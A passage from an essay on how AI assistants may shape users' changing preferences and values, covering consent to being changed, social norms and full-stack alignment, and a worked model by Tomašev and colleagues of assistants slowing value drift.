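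A simpler idea is to ask people beforehand how they are willing to be changed. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly express this, because people in it score the machine's actions but not the changes in themselves. Letting people score those changes too would allow Diana to agree to nudges while she is rested. It would not settle what to do about Alice, who gave clear instructions in advance and now wants to cancel them. If the assistant always obeys her first instructions, she can never legitimately change her mind.

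A system could follow social norms instead of choosing between a person's selves. A personal trainer may nag a client who hired him, but an editor should not publish falsehoods, even if readers come to enjoy them. Under norms like these, a system can treat Diana and Bob differently without comparing anyone's scores. Kanwal and Tran discuss *full-stack alignment*, a proposal to build explicit representations of norms, roles and obligations into AI systems and the institutions around them. They object that it describes a good result but gives no method for training a system to produce it.

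Norms also change, and AI assistants may slow the change. Tomašev and colleagues model this with three quantities: a person's values V, her assistant's estimate of them M, and the values E that would suit current conditions best. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. Experience moves V a fraction w of the way towards E, while the assistant pulls V a fraction α of the way back towards M, which reflects her past. Leaving out friends and random changes, if E moves steadily by v per step, her values settle at a distance behind it of

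E − V = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Suppose conditions move by 1 unit a year and w is 0.25. Without an assistant, the user stays 4 units behind. With α = 0.2, she is 12 units behind if the assistant updates slowly (λ = 0.1) and 6 units behind if it updates faster (λ = 0.4). She may not notice, because in the model she trusts the assistant as long as it agrees with her, even if neither of them fits the conditions.

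Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should keep adapting to their users instead of holding them to old values. This follows from their equations, but the equations also imply that any assistant with some influence makes people adapt more slowly. The model also assumes that there is a best set of values for the conditions and that people gain by moving towards it. They acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes a moral duty, but their model does not distinguish someone who resists for good reasons from someone whose assistant is holding her back.
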